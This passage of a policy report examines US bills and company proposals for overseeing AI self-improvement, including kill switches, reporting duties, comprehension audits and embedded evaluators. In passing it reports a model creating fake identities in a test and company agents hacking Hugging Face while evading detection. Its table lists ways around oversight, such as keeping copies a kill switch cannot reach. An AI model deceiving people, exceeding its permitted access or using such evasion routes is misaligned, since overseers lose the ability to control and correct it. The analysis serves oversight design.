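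How much research the ban would stop depends on what counts as a model improving itself. Suppose AI agents at a company develop a new training method, test it and use it to train a successor, and an engineer approves each stage after reading a summary. If this counts as self-improvement, the ban would cover a lot of research that companies are already trying to automate. If the engineer's approval makes the research human-led, a company could comply by hiring someone just to approve each stage. The agency would then need to define adequate supervision to enforce the ban.

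Employees who disable safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment systems would face criminal penalties, as would people who knowingly deploy an unauthorised system. The penalties would give an engineer a good reason to refuse an order to turn off the logs. They could also make that engineer a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a failure that others helped cause. If an engineer turns off a slow monitor to meet an executive's impossible deadline, only the engineer has disabled a safeguard. Requiring executives to certify the safeguards, as American financial law requires them to certify company accounts, would spread the risk more fairly.

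Khanna may not have introduced the bill yet. His office's *Press Releases* (2026) page lists no announcement of it between 17 September and 14 November, although a member of Congress can introduce a bill without a press release.

### Other federal bills

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence. The summary from Sanders's office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines it partly as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers a system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would pause development of advanced AI until a new federal body had rules and a review process in place.

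According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), companies would then have to submit plans to a Department of Artificial Intelligence before development and get its final approval before public deployment. This would involve the government much earlier than any existing state law does. But a plan can describe only the research that people expect, and AI agents may change a project's direction within days.

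The bill would also ban systems with "precursor" traits, including the ability to deceive humans or modify their own functions. These terms are very broad. The ban on systems that can deceive people might apply to models that companies already sell, since Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities during AISI's test in July. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wanted a "more measured approach". In September, Semafor reported growing consensus behind a separate bipartisan Senate bill and presented the progressives' proposals as a stricter alternative.

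The Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to be able to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down", according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), published by Lieu's office. The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, could order a company to slow or stop a system that can cause catastrophic harm. Companies would also have to report incidents, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The maximum penalty would be $20 million per violation, according to Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*.

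The Act would secure control without understanding, because none of these provisions requires anyone to follow the research.

Anthropic's draft would give the government less power to intervene. Politico published the bill in October, while the company was circulating it confidentially in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That would be hard to show for an unfinished model, because most of the evidence would be inside the company. The draft would also override some state laws, but Anthropic has promised to rewrite that wording.

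A more modest bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have the government measure self-improvement before deciding what to do about it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests advanced models, would track these capabilities. Rep. Whitesides's office presents the bill as a response to *Pacing the Frontier*. In that statement, signed in July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. Tracking would not put a supervisor in any company, but an agency that has to decide when to lift a ban needs a way to tell how close companies are to self-improvement.

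### What OpenAI proposes

OpenAI wants governments to set binding rules, including international ones. Lehane, its head of global affairs, wrote on 9 September that the industry should not pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely". OpenAI aims to build automated researchers that work under human supervision. Lehane wants governments to agree on how to measure progress towards self-improvement, preserve meaningful human control and decide when development should slow or stop. He doesn't explain how much a person would have to understand for research to count as supervised.

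OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published twelve days later, proposes a mechanism to make national and international standards compatible, as well as common measurements and incident reporting. OpenAI also lists "finding ways for people to remain part of the self-improvement loop" among its goals. This is a weaker aim than supervision, which also requires understanding.

The proposal most relevant to research is OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September), which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any leading-edge training run that uses reinforcement learning. A legal requirement like this would apply long before release and would create an approval gate, because somebody would have to read the document and decide whether the run may continue. OpenAI calls full safety cases an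 aspiration and admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

OpenAI does not want the federal government to make that decision. Under its blueprint, CAISI's role would be to evaluate the most capable models and recommend safeguards, "not to approve or block deployments" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*). The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) calls the blueprint's approach to state laws "reverse federalism", in which Congress would adopt rules like those in California, New York and Illinois and then override the states. None of those laws seems to require human supervision, so Congress could adopt a national rule without that requirement and prevent states from adding it.

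OpenAI's position has continued to change. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

### What a regulator would have to observe

These laws and bills use a few kinds of rule, which require different evidence to enforce. The table also includes a general duty to supervise research for comparison, although none of the laws or bills clearly contains one.

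| Rule | What a regulator would have to observe | Easiest way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on self-improvement | Which training takes place, and how much people contributed to it | Add a person who approves everything |
| Duty to supervise | Whether the responsible people understand the work and can stop it | Coach a few people before each inspection |
| Duty to report | Incidents and risks that the company left out | Avoid looking closely for incidents |
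| Power to shut down | A danger while there is still time to act, and whether every copy stops | Keep copies that the switch doesn't reach |

A regulator could probably detect most of the largest training runs from the chips and electricity they use, but that would not show whether people or agents had designed them. To enforce a ban on self-improvement, inspectors would need records of who proposed each idea, who wrote the code and who decided to continue. Agents can also improve a model through many small experiments, which from the outside look much like other computing work.

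A regulator can enforce a duty to supervise by testing understanding on a sample of the research, even though nobody can observe understanding directly. Bodkin and colleagues' comprehension audits give a rough idea of how many auditors this would take. If 25% of the research would fail, 17 audits per company should be enough to find a failure, so five companies would need 85 audits every three months. A pair of auditors can do about 26 in that time, so four pairs would be enough, or six if auditors recognise only 60% of failures.

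Eight or twelve auditors is a small number for a government agency, but qualified people are scarce, and the regulator would need several times as many if failures were rarer. Current law includes no duty to supervise a sample of automated research, but such a duty looks more practical than its absence suggests.

Reports are easy to collect, but their main weakness is that a company can report only what it has noticed. Even an honest report from OpenAI's response team just before the main attack on Hugging Face would have left out that the agents were communicating with each other. To find omissions, a regulator needs access to the logs or help from employees who have seen them.

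The power to shut a system down has the same problem, and the regulator has much less time to act. OpenAI took about 12 days to discover that its own agents were behind that attack. Until then, a kill switch in Washington would have been useless, because nobody knew which company's agents to stop. The regulator also has to know that the switch works, which it could test with an unannounced drill.

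### Company commitments to outside evaluators

A regulator could get much of this evidence from people who already work inside the companies. Several companies have promised access to outside evaluators, but no law yet requires them to give that access. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR employee-like access. It was also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Anthropic had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

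Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's promise of employee-level access. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for a secure on-site environment, discussions with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. Mowshowitz thinks the agreements plausibly satisfy the Accord but fall short of Altman's pledge. He still welcomes them because OpenAI made them voluntarily.

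The two commitments differ because the Accord, as Anthropic describes it, calls for companies to work with evaluators. A company could do that by letting them test a finished model, but such a test would miss risks that depend on the company's own procedures. Apollo Research points out that some risks do, for example on whether the company's monitors cover every agent.

Open letters and research groups have proposed more specific terms. In September, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) called for evaluators to have full editorial control and for their payment not to depend on their findings. The signatories also want companies to admit several evaluator organisations and let them publish their disagreements. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment of how companies monitor their internal agents, what those agents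 are permitted to do, and whether the models are aligned. Evaluators would publish detailed reports at least quarterly and have a clear way to escalate concerns.

A regulator would learn a lot about automated monitoring from GovAI's list, but much less about the human supervisors. An evaluator could find that monitors cover every agent without checking whether the researchers understand the experiments they approve. Adding a few comprehension audits to each quarterly report would fill this gap, and the evaluators would already have most of the access they need to do them.

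Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. Khanna's bill would address the last problem by having the auditors report to an agency that can refuse a licence. At present, Anthropic decides whether to act on what METR finds.
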